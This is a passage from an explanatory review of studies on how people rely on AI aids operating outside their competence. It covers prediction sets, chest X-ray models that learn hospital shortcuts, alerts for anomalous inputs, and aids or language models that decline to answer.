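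The researchers classed a photograph as easy if the classifier gave the right label a probability of at least about 49%, and as hard otherwise, regardless of how difficult people found it. For the easy altered photographs, every display included the right label, and people did better with shorter displays. They were right 89.6% of the time when they saw only the top label, 85.7% with ten labels and 79.5% with a prediction set.

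On the hard altered photographs, the classifier's top label was almost always wrong, and the order of the groups changed. The table gives each group's estimated accuracy, separately for photographs with smaller and larger prediction sets.

| Hard altered photographs | Average labels in set | No aid | Top label | Top ten labels | Prediction set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller sets | 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
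| Larger sets | 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Prediction sets clearly helped with the photographs in the first row. In the second row, people with a set did no better than people with no aid, and people who saw the top label or the top ten labels did worse. As Zhang and colleagues conclude, those who did worse would probably have found the right label more often without the aid.

Much of the prediction sets' advantage over the other displays comes from including the right label more often. The sets contained it for 90% of the photographs in each row, while the top ten contained it for only 60% in one row and 20% in the other. The sets reached 90% without a guarantee, but Zhang and colleagues found that about 80% was more typical for other selections of altered photographs. They don't know whether long lists would still help if the right label were missing more often.

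Whether to show a prediction set or only the top label depends on how often the classifier fails. Averaging the two rows, people with sets were 19 points more accurate than people with the top label on hard altered photographs and 10 points less accurate on easy ones. People would therefore be more accurate overall with sets if more than about a third of the altered photographs were hard for the classifier. In the experiment, half were hard because the researchers had balanced the two kinds. A team labelling photographs from a slightly dirty camera might have few hard ones and do better with the top label alone.

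The number of labels in a set was a poor guide to how hard people found these photographs, although a list of 91 labels could serve as a warning because it suggests that the aid is very uncertain. People without an aid found photographs with about 30 labels much harder than those with about 91. There were only ten photographs of each kind, so this reversal could be an accident of the selection, but it fits the evidence that people and models have difficulty with different pictures.

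People chose answers outside the displayed labels more often when the photographs were altered. Among those shown ten labels, 95% took all their answers for unaltered photographs from the list, but only 25% did so for altered ones. Some drop was expected because there were three times as many altered photographs, but if people had been equally likely to use the list on every photograph, the share would have fallen only to about 86%. Among those shown prediction sets, it fell from 90% to 48%, compared with 73% expected by the same calculation. Among those shown only the top label, it fell from 39% to 3%, compared with an expected 6%, so this group provides little evidence of a change.

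The participants with ten labels may therefore have noticed that the right one was often missing. They could notice this by comparing the labels with the picture, without thinking about what the classifier was trained on. Some of those who trusted the aid said they trusted labels with high probabilities more, which would mislead them about the squirrel.

### Noisy pictures that the aid had trained on

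Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, report that people used an aid much better. They asked 132 people to sort 256 photographs into 16 categories, with eight levels of a noise that breaks up shapes. For 192 of the photographs, each person had an aid that displayed all 16 categories and shaded the more probable ones in darker green. Depending on the group, the aid was less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. Participants learned the right answer after every photograph.

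All three aids improved people's accuracy, including the one that was less accurate than people when used alone. To see how much improvement was possible, the researchers counted a photograph as right if either the person or the aid would have got it right. If each were right on 70% of the photographs and their errors were independent, this would give 91%. Someone who only chose between the two answers would have to pick the right one whenever they differed and one was right to reach that figure. Participants came close to the corresponding figure in their own task, possibly in part by combining clues. For example, someone who can make out four legs and sees both "bear" and "chair" shaded green might rule out the chair because the outline looks furry.

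Tejeda Lemus and colleagues attribute the good results to people's skill with everyday pictures, the feedback, and the requirement that participants state their confidence in each answer. They didn't vary any of these, so their experiment can't show which one mattered.

Participants also did much better than the aid alone on photographs where they reported low confidence, so the aid tended to be weak on those photographs too. People's own doubt might be a good cue to the aid's limits after all, but participants stated their confidence while looking at the aid's shading, so a spread of pale green squares could have caused some of the doubt. The eight levels of noise may also have made the same photographs difficult for both the participants and the aid.

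The photographs looked strange to people, but they were in distribution for the aid because the researchers had trained it on all the noise levels in the experiment. Participants were learning how far to rely on the aid under conditions covered by its training, and they received a correction after every attempt. We can't tell from the results what they would have done if the aid had not been trained on that kind of noise.

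The two kinds of noise that Geirhos and colleagues compared in 2018 would make a good test. Researchers could show everyone the same photographs with uniform noise, and give half the participants an aid trained on that noise and the other half an aid trained on salt-and-pepper noise. The pictures would look equally strange to both groups, but the second aid's accuracy would be close to chance. If participants who got no feedback relied less on the second aid, their only cues would have been its answers and its stated confidence.

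## Chest X-rays from another hospital and alerts for anomalous inputs

A chest X-ray from another hospital can be out of distribution for an AI aid, though it usually looks ordinary to a radiologist. Hospitals use different scanners, process and compress images differently, place different markers beside the patient, and treat different kinds of patients.

This matters more because training adjusts a model to use anything in the image that helps it predict disease, not only the lungs. If one hospital mostly X-rays very sick patients, any sign that an image comes from there is evidence of disease. Researchers call such a sign a shortcut. The direction of the light in the photographs of tissue samples was a shortcut that worked until the lighting changed.

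### How a pneumonia model used the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the images from each of the other two sources.

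The researchers trained models on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai, or both. They measured each model's AUC, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Trained on | New images from the same source | Images from the other large hospital | Images from Indiana |
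| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Both single-hospital models did significantly worse at the other large hospital, and the joint model did significantly worse in Indiana. The single-hospital models' smaller drops in Indiana could be due to chance, but only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the statistical test could easily have missed a real decline.

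The 0.931 is the highest score in the table, but the same model scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did better on the combined test set because it could use which hospital an image came from. Suppose we randomly pick one image with pneumonia and one without from that set. In about 74% of such pairs, the first is from Mount Sinai and the second is from the NIH, so a model that scores every Mount Sinai image higher ranks the pair correctly. In about 25%, both images come from the same hospital, and such a model has an even chance of ranking them correctly. A model that ignores the lungs and uses only the hospital would therefore have an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 when they ranked the images by hospital alone.

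A second model, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the tokens would not have prevented the model from identifying the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty.

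To test whether models use such clues, Zech and colleagues built training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the model scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana. The rise is strong evidence that the model used the hospital as a shortcut. The fall in Indiana is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap.

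Some shortcuts work in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a model can learn to find the tube instead of the collapse. It would pass a test on any hospital's images if they included treated patients, but in an emergency department it might miss the patients who don't have a tube yet.

### Better on average, worse on most of the images

Newer models still do worse on X-rays from other hospitals. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that models trained on PadChest, a public collection of X-rays, lost roughly 0.2 to 0.3 in AUC on two other collections. A hospital buying an aid can at least compare several models on its own X-rays and choose the one with the best average performance. However, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures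 from Spurious Correlations*, found that the average can hide a large group of images for which that model is a poor choice.

They trained 1,800 models on four public collections to tell X-rays with an abnormal finding from those without. They then tested the models on 71,433 images from an institution that had contributed no training data. Models that did better on familiar images also tended to do better on the new ones (correlation 0.85). Researchers often take such a pattern as evidence that shortcuts do little harm in practice.

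Salaudeen and colleagues recorded which models got which of the new images right. They then had a program search for a set of images, S, that makes

corr(accuracy on familiar images, accuracy on S)

as low as possible. The size of S is fixed in advance. Since nobody could check every possible set, the program gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights in small steps. It uses only some of the models for the search, and the researchers then check whether the pattern holds for models that played no part in it.

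The correlation reversed to −0.83 on a set of 50,000 images, so models that were better on familiar X-rays tended to be worse on these. It was still −0.46 on a set of 55,000, or 77% of the images, but stayed at 0.84 on a random set of the same size. The reversed sets made up a smaller share of some other collections in the study, about 6% of a collection of sketches and half of a collection of online comments.

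*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, MIT EECS's account of this work, describes some of the best models at one hospital as the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. That is more dramatic than the result, which concerns images rather than patients and describes a tendency across many models. An invented example with two models shows how an average can conceal such a reversal.

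| | 75 selected images | Other 25 images | All 100 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 78% | 96% | 82.5% |
| Model B | 80% | 72% | 78% |

Model A has the better average but is worse on three-quarters of the images, though by only two points. A correlation shows how the models rank but not how much they differ, so a model can rank last on most of a hospital's images and still be within its competence on them.

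Shortcuts may not be the whole explanation either, because the collections differ in their labelling guidelines. If radiologists at the new institution report faint shadows that the others would have ignored, a model that had learned the first hospitals' practice very well would get more of these images "wrong" than one that had learned it less well. Salaudeen and colleagues checked the images that models misclassified most often and found a much weaker reversal or none. This counts against random labelling errors as the explanation, but a consistent difference in practice could still contribute.

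### What a radiologist could notice

She would learn very little from a single image. Salaudeen and colleagues found, for instance, that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the lung's lining. But 68% of the selected images had one such label, compared with 61% of all the new images, and nobody could pick out the selected images from a difference that small. The reversal also appears only when models are compared, and a radiologist normally sees the output of only one.

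Even visible differences can seem irrelevant. Zech and colleagues trained a model to tell Mount Sinai's departments apart, and it correctly assigned every portable X-ray in the test to the inpatient wards or the emergency department. The researchers later found that these departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency images were stored in inverted colours, with air appearing white. They discovered this only when they looked through the images by hand. A radiologist who noticed the inversion would have had no medical reason to worry, because the lungs are the same in either version.

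She could look at a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the aid's answer. Heat over the patient's neck would be a good reason to doubt a diagnosis of pneumonia. Heat over the lungs is less reassuring than it seems, since most regions of an image can reveal which hospital it came from.

The patient's history might help more. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) sorts patients by how likely each condition was before the X-ray. For fluid around the lungs, the AUC was 0.942 in the quarter of patients least likely to have it and 0.876 in the quarter most likely to. For partly collapsed lung tissue, it fell from 0.831 to 0.738. A physician often knows which group her patient belongs to, but she would need someone to tell her that the aid is weaker when she already suspects the condition.

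A run of odd results is a more natural warning, but it can mislead. Zech and colleagues set each model to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases. Of the images that the joint model flagged, 49% showed pneumonia at Mount Sinai but only 1.3% did in Indiana. A radiologist who moved from New York to Indiana would find that almost all the flags were false alarms, and she might decide that the aid didn't work there. But pneumonia was so rare in the Indiana images that the figure would have been only 1.8% even if the model had caught the same share of cases and cleared the same share of healthy patients as at Mount Sinai. Most of the rise in false alarms would therefore come from the change in patients.

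An increase in missed cases, by contrast, is harder to notice when the disease is rare. Suppose an aid misses 5% of pneumonia cases at one hospital and 15% at another. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, a radiologist who reads 1,000 X-rays can expect the aid to miss 1.5 cases at the second hospital instead of 0.5 at the first. She probably wouldn't notice the difference, even if she caught every missed case herself. If 34% have pneumonia, she can expect 51 misses instead of 17 and has a fair chance of noticing.

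An aid's accuracy can also change within a single hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports on a model for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The model's AUC was 0.76 on images collected up to February 2021 and 0.67 on a second set, collected at the same institution up to January 2022. Radiologists there would not have had a change of hospital as a reason to doubt the model's output.

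### Detectors for unsuitable medical inputs

If users can't see that an image is unfamiliar, a detector might alert them. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, tried this with health models that could run on a phone. Their skin classifier was right on 92% of images like those it had trained on and 74% of images from a related collection. It only had labels for skin lesions, and it labelled every photograph of a face as a lesion of the blood vessels. The accuracy of a lung-sound classifier fell from 78.5% to 2.1% on recordings from another stethoscope. Guessing among its four labels would have given about 25%, so its errors must have been systematic.

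Park and colleagues then computed out-of-distribution scores from each model's internal features or its raw scores. In most cases, their detectors separated unsuitable inputs from suitable ones with over 95% accuracy. Many of the unsuitable inputs, such as faces, cars and people laughing, were very different from the training data. Inputs that resemble the training data are harder to detect. In *Out of distribution detection for skin and malaria images* (2021), researchers left one kind of skin lesion out of the training data and found that their detector did worse on it than on other unfamiliar images, because it looked so much like the lesions in the training data.

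A good detector can still produce mostly false alarms. Park and colleagues set the thresholds of two of their detectors so that about 5% of ordinary inputs would trigger an alert. Suppose a clinic takes 1,000 images, of which 10 are unsuitable, and a detector at that threshold catches 95% of the unsuitable ones. It will raise about 59 alerts, of which only about one in six will be correct. Clinicians who see many needless alerts tend to start ignoring them, a problem known as alert fatigue.

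Nearly every Mount Sinai image differs recognizably from NIH images, so a sufficiently sensitive detector on a model trained on NIH images would flag almost all of them. Those alerts would be useful to whoever is deciding whether to install the aid, but would do little to help a radiologist tell which of the day's 200 answers to doubt.

Guérin and colleagues had already shown that detecting unfamiliar images differs from detecting errors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested detectors on everyday photographs. One detector, which compares each image with its nearest training examples, separated unfamiliar from familiar images with an AUC of 0.88, but the classifier's errors from its correct answers with an AUC of only 0.63. Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images farthest from the training data, but this failed to find the sets on which better models did worse. The distance measures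 how different an image looks, but a shortcut fails when a familiar-looking sign no longer goes with the disease.

### What eight physicians said about alerts

Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, asked how doctors would respond to such warnings. Four radiologists and four other physicians each looked at 26 chest X-rays for pneumonia, with an aid's answer and confidence beside every image, and thought aloud. When the answer was "pneumonia", they also saw a heat map. On some images, a coloured box drew attention to one of four anomalies:

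- The aid's confidence was unusually high, at 97% to 99%.
- Its confidence was unusually low, at 53% to 55%, where 50% means completely unsure.
- The heat map focused on something outside the lungs.
- The input was unlike the training data, because it looked like a child's X-ray.

All four non-radiologists wanted the alert for unusual inputs, but only one of the four radiologists did. Four of the eight participants said it led them to disregard the aid's answer. One found an aid "making an excuse for itself" a nuisance, and another had to read the message several times to understand it. Another objection was that "the confidence really says everything that I need to know." With a real aid, the confidence score would not be enough for inputs like the squirrel that a classifier rates 97% "cat".

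The low-confidence alert also appealed to all the non-radiologists, but the radiologists were divided over it. Three radiologists said that when they saw it, they knew they could disregard the aid. Radensky and colleagues suggest that non-radiologists rely on the aid more and so gain more from learning when it is unreliable. All but one participant wanted the high-confidence alert, mainly so that they would reconsider when they disagreed with the aid. Two of them worried that it would push them towards the aid's answer.

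Participants often spotted a misplaced heat map without any alert. One participant trusted the aid more after seeing the alert, because it showed that the system could at least detect when its heat map was misplaced. A warning can thus make an aid seem more competent in general.

Eight people can suggest reasons like these, but eight is too few to show how common the reactions are. If radiologists and other physicians were equally likely to want the alert for unusual inputs, a split as uneven as four against one would still happen about 14% of the time. The alerts were mock-ups on slides. The researchers picked the "unusual" images by hand from the dataset the model had trained on, and they changed one correct answer to a wrong one to get enough errors. Well over half of the images belonged to an anomaly scenario, so participants had far more reason to take the alerts seriously than they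 would on an ordinary ward.

### Whether alerts make decisions better

Radensky and colleagues then tested the two confidence alerts with 33 radiologists. Each radiologist rated how suspicious an X-ray looked on a seven-point scale, saw the aid's answer, and rated the X-ray again. Each did this for nine images with alerts and nine without. Each set included two answers with very high confidence and two with very low confidence, and one answer in each pair was wrong.

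The alerts made no significant difference to how far people moved towards the right answer, whether the aid was right or wrong. This is weak evidence against alerts in general. The researchers used only images on which five experts agreed, and participants were right about seven of the eight extreme-confidence images before they saw the aid's answer, so there was little left to correct. The alerts also repeated information on the screen, since a radiologist who reads "51%" already knows that the aid is unsure.

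They left out the alert for unusual inputs because it seemed to need redesigning first, although it would have told the radiologists something new. They describe an experiment by Suresh and colleagues that comes closer to testing such an alert. Participants who received information about a model's training data were less likely to follow its wrong recommendations on abnormal images, but they were no more accurate. They may have replaced one wrong answer with another, or also rejected some correct recommendations.

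Park and colleagues had a more encouraging result. They converted their out-of-distribution score into a confidence score that users could read, and report that participants making a medical decision trusted only results with a high score. So people may well act on such a score if they understand it. Whether they should depends on the detector. An X-ray that resembles the training data would get a high score even if the aid had relied on a marker in the corner of the image.

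A designer could also withhold the answer when the aid is unreliable. Radensky and colleagues asked six of the physicians in their first study about this. Two did not want a suggestion then, but the other four wanted one for at least some kinds of anomaly.

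## Aids that decline to answer in wildlife and personal finance tasks

An aid that withholds a doubtful answer can't mislead its user with it, but the user then has to decide alone, often on the hardest cases. In selective prediction, the aid answers some cases and leaves the rest to a person. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may refuse to classify an input. Researchers call such a refusal an abstention, or a deferral to the person.

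### Coverage and selective risk

The simplest rule uses the aid's own confidence. A designer sets a threshold, and the aid shows its answer only if its confidence is at least that high. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose an aid would answer ten questions like this if it had to answer them all:

| Confidence | 99% | 97% | 95% | 92% | 88% | 81% | 74% | 66% | 58% | 52% |
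| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

The designer can then choose among thresholds:

| Threshold | Questions answered | Coverage | Wrong answers shown | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |
| 70% | 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 85% | 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
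| 90% | 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |

Raising the threshold usually reduces both the number of answers and the error rate among them. But raising it from 70% to 85% removes two right answers and leaves the high-confidence mistake, so selective risk goes up. A threshold can only remove low-confidence errors, and the squirrel that a classifier rates 97% "cat" would pass every threshold in the table.

The accuracy of person and aid together also depends on what the person does with the remaining cases. If c is the coverage, r the selective risk and h the person's accuracy on the cases left to her, their expected accuracy is

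c(1 − r) + (1 − c)h

With the 70% threshold, they can expect 6 + 3h right answers out of ten, and with the 90% threshold 4 + 6h, where h is the share of the cases she receives that she gets right. If she gets 80% of them right, the higher threshold is better (8.8 against 8.4). If she gets half right, the lower one is better (7.5 against 7), and the higher one does no better than an aid that answers everything.

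Designers often estimate h from past answers that people gave without an aid. This assumes that people treat a case the same way whether or not they know an aid has passed it to them.

### Wildlife photographs that the aid passed on

Bondi and colleagues tested that assumption with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Wind and heat also set the cameras off, so about seven in ten pictures contain no animal. A model scored each photograph from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain an animal. The aid deferred when the score fell between two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂, where the model was less confident than it was near 0 or 1. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds to find the pair that would make person and model most accurate together, given a limit on how many photographs people could check.

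They chose to defer about 1% of the photographs, which they estimated would leave people at most three hours of work a month instead of 302. In a test on about 150,000 photographs, the model deferred 1,297. It would have been right on 57.7% of those, compared with 97.8% of the ones it kept, so its scores did identify a group of photographs on which it was less accurate. But it kept so many photographs that they still contained about six in seven of its errors.

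The researchers then showed 198 people recruited online 80 photographs on which the model had deferred. They chose the photographs so that the model's prediction was right for exactly half. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. The researchers did not tell participants that the model had deferred on all 80.

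| Message | People's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

(The two approximate figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.) The note alone raised accuracy by 3.5 points over no message (p < 0.001). People may have inferred that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but the researchers didn't measure how long anyone looked.

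The prediction did the most harm when it was wrong and came without the note. People were then right only 41.9% of the time, compared with about 51% under the other messages. Without any message, people were right on about 66% of the photographs that the model got right and 51% of those it got wrong. Seeing the prediction raised the first figure by 5.1 points and lowered the second by 8.7. On net, about 15% of people's wrong answers became right and about 17% of their right answers became wrong, so they followed good and bad predictions about equally readily. The loss was larger than the gain because people had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

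This is little evidence that people can recognize when the model is outside its competence, but those who saw only a prediction had no sign that the model was unsure, and it had been right on nine of their ten practice photographs. The note seems to have given people that sign, because wrong predictions no longer pushed them below 50% when the note appeared alongside.

Even with the best message, people did badly on the deferred photographs, because they and the model tended to find the same ones difficult. At 61.9% accuracy on the 1,297 deferred photographs, out of 150,000 in total, people would get only about 54 more right than the model would have. The note also helped two experts who knew the Serengeti pictures, but Bondi and colleagues don't expect the detailed pattern to hold for other tasks or other kinds of people.

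### Clinicians and a partly silent aid

In medicine, an aid may answer several questions about one patient and decline only some of them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians who treat patients in hospital for sudden breathing failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause it, alone or together, and each needs its own treatment. The clinicians handled three cases without an aid and then six with one. Some clinicians saw all the aid's predictions, right or wrong. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few right ones.

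The table covers the decisions on which the aid's prediction was wrong, or was one of the few right ones that it withheld.

| | Correct decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No aid | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. For example, if a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the aid marks heart failure as likely but defers on pneumonia, the clinician might treat the heart failure and forget the antibiotics. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may take a deferral as a negative prediction, or that the conditions with a visible prediction come to mind more easily. Before their first case with the aid, everyone in this group had to confirm that the withheld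 prediction could be either positive or negative.

The 78 clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed treatments 2 percentage points more often when the aid deferred than when they worked alone, while the other 181 missed them 13 points more often. Experience may teach people how to respond when an aid defers. But the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people, and the researchers had not planned to compare these groups.

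The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real aid would have to guess which of its predictions were wrong, so it would show some wrong ones. Even with nearly ideal abstentions, the clinicians were still seven points less accurate than without an aid, although that gap could be due to chance.

### Personal finance advice with gaps

An abstention may also change how people treat the advice they get afterwards. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, recruited 600 people online and analysed data from the 455 who passed checks on attention and understanding. Each made eight decisions about money, including how a 30-year-old should invest $20,000 for retirement. A fund that adjusts its investments over time and a mix of 60% stocks and 40% bonds both counted as good answers, but a gold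 fund did not. Every question had two good answers, so the aid could disagree with someone who had chosen well and still give good advice.

Participants chose an answer, saw the aid's response and could then change their choice. They never learned which answers were right. The aid gave advice every time to 213 of them. For the other 242, it displayed "No advice available" on two questions picked at random from questions three to six. The researchers had told this group that the aid would give advice only when it was likely to be highly valuable.

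On the last two questions, both groups got advice that differed from their first answer. The researchers counted how often people switched to the advised answer, separately for the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest and for everyone else.

| | Advice every time | Advice with gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-rated experts: followed the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others: followed the advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
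| Self-rated experts: final answer right | 78% | 87% |
| Others: final answer right | 90% | 85% |

Gaps in the aid's advice made self-rated experts more willing to follow later advice and seemed to make other people less willing. The difference between these two effects is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.016), but the drop among the others could be chance. How expert people thought they were predicted their response to the gaps, but their actual accuracy on earlier questions did not.

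The self-rated experts did not become keener on advice. Among those whose first answer was wrong, about 61% followed the advice before the first gap and 67% afterwards. When advice was constant, the share fell from 57% to 41% over the same period, although all the advice was good.

Wolczynski and colleagues explain this by cognitive burden, the effort of comparing each recommendation with one's own judgement and deciding whether to follow it. A confident person already has an answer she likes, so each recommendation gives her extra work, and eventually she stops making the comparison. A missing recommendation spares her some of that work. It doesn't spare someone who feels unsure about credit cards and pension funds, because without advice she has to solve the problem herself. In a questionnaire after the task, self-rated experts reported less burden when some recommendations were missing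 (2.14 on a five-point scale, against 2.64 when none were), while the others reported 2.81 in both cases.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence that burden caused the change is weak. The researchers estimated that lower burden increased the self-rated experts' acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a difference of about 15. They found almost no effect of the gaps apart from burden, but they assumed that any such effect was the same for everyone, so a rise among self-rated experts and a fall among the others could have cancelled out. They also measured burden only at the end, so people may have called the advice tiresome because they had ignored it.

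Irritation at being contradicted is another possibility. On the two questions where one group got no advice, the aid recommended a different good answer to the other group, even to people who had already chosen well. Over the first six questions, it contradicted people with constant advice about three times and people whose advice had gaps about once. Among the 55 self-rated experts with constant advice, those whom the aid contradicted more often were no less likely to follow it later. This counts against irritation, but the sample is too small to rule it out.

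Wolczynski and colleagues placed the gaps in the aid's advice at random, regardless of how hard a question was or how good the advice would have been. They kept the advice equally good in both groups, so that any difference would come from the experience of an aid that sometimes abstains. Their experiment therefore can't show whether people cope well when an aid abstains because a case is hard. It also can't show the usual benefit of abstention, because the aid had no bad advice to withhold. On the third to sixth questions, both groups' first answers were about equally accurate, but final answers were right 83% of the time in the group with gaps and 91% in the group without them.

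Following the aid more often was better here only because its advice was always good. If the aid had been operating outside its competence, the self-rated experts' growing reluctance to follow it might have protected them.

### Whether the remaining answers seem safer

When an aid declines its doubtful cases, people may assume that every answer it does give is right. Some extra trust is reasonable. In the ten-question example, 30% of the aid's answers are wrong if it answers everything, but only 14% are wrong if it declines whenever its confidence is below 70%. The remaining wrong answer has 88% confidence, and people may be more likely to trust it when no doubtful answers appear alongside it.

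Labels on misinformation may have a similar effect. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which describes a tool that highlights fallacies in web pages, explains the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some content lead people to consider the unlabelled content more accurate than it is. One person who tried the tool worried that readers would assume the text without highlights was fine. The analogy is imperfect because readers can still see a claim that carries a warning, whereas an aid that abstains shows no answer.

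The finance experiment did not show this effect, even though its instructions described any advice the aid gave as "high-confidence, high-value input". On the last two questions, people rated their confidence in the aid's advice at about 68 out of 100 if the aid had sometimes abstained and 71 if it never had. In the experiments on outlier warnings, people also did not treat the absence of a warning as a sign that a case was ordinary. Perhaps people draw conclusions from an aid's silence less readily than designers might expect.

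The clinicians' missed treatments suggest the opposite, if they happened because the visible predictions drew attention away from the other conditions. But Jabbour and colleagues' main results concern decisions where the aid deferred or was wrong, so they don't show whether clinicians followed the remaining predictions more closely.

The worry is reasonable but untested, because none of these experiments measured how often people accept a confident wrong answer from an aid that has abstained elsewhere. A researcher could test it by giving two groups the ten questions above, showing one group all the answers and the other only the seven most confident, and counting how many people in each group accept the answer to the fifth question.

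### How well language models abstain

A chatbot that always gives an answer may make its users less cautious. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice are less willing to admit they don't know something, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. A model that responded "I don't know" when appropriate might encourage users to do the same.

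In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models decline to answer questions that have no definite answer. They collected 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 of this kind. Some rest on a false assumption, some ask about things nobody knows, and others leave out something essential. For example, a dog owner gives the prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A good reply would ask for the weight. The researchers counted any reply that withheld a definite answer as an abstention, including a request for more information.

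How often models declined to answer varied widely between question sets. They almost always declined on one set about things nobody knows, and almost never on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models were hardly better. Meta's Llama 3.1 performed about the same with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as with 405 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason step by step before answering made them worse at abstaining. Abstention fell by 24% on average in two reasoning models compared with the models they were built from. The reasoning models often wrote down doubts but gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. A user who reads only the final answer never sees those doubts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that the internal workings of reasoning models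 reflect that a problem has no solution, even when their answers don't mention it.

Instructions that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model without making them abstain much more often on questions they should have answered. The tested models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores may not hold for systems in use in late 2026. The scores also contain some error, because another language model judged which replies were abstentions, and it agreed with human judges 88% of the time.

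Later work suggests that one confidence threshold may not be enough. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that, in five models of up to 14 billion parameters, identifying unanswerable questions requires a signal other than the model's uncertainty about its answer. If someone asks what year the Eiffel Tower moved to Lyon, a model might give a year with high confidence, and a confidence threshold would not block the answer.

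A question can be outside a model's competence and still be answerable. A specialist could answer a question about a rare disease that a model gets wrong, whereas nobody can work out the right dose for a dog without knowing its weight. *PhantomBench* (2026) comes closer to testing the limits of competence by asking models about concepts that don't exist. It finds that how a model responds to invented concepts is a good guide to how it responds to real but rare ones, which it has presumably seen little text about.

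*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained to reply "I don't know" when abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering. The prompt sets the reward for abstaining, c, between 0.2 and 0.8. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, abstaining scores higher on average when the model's chance of being right is below c, so c works like the confidence threshold in the ten-question example. A developer could set c high for medical questions and low for a pub quiz.

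When the researchers tested this model on questions from AbstentionBench, they found that the benchmark labels each question as answerable or unanswerable without accounting for the model's ability. A very hard mathematics problem counts as answerable even for a model that can't solve it, so declining is scored as a mistake even though a user would want the model to decline. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) also points out that existing benchmarks classify questions without identifying why a particular model can't answer them. Because the same problem can be easy for one model and impossible for another, researchers would have to measure how often each model solves it before judging whether the model should have declined.

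## Teaching people where an aid fails in traffic scenes and content moderation

Developers could teach people beforehand which questions an aid would probably get wrong, instead of having the aid decline them. Researchers call this onboarding. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) mentions an experiment in which seven hand-picked examples helped online workers identify cases where an aid failed at answering questions about pictures.

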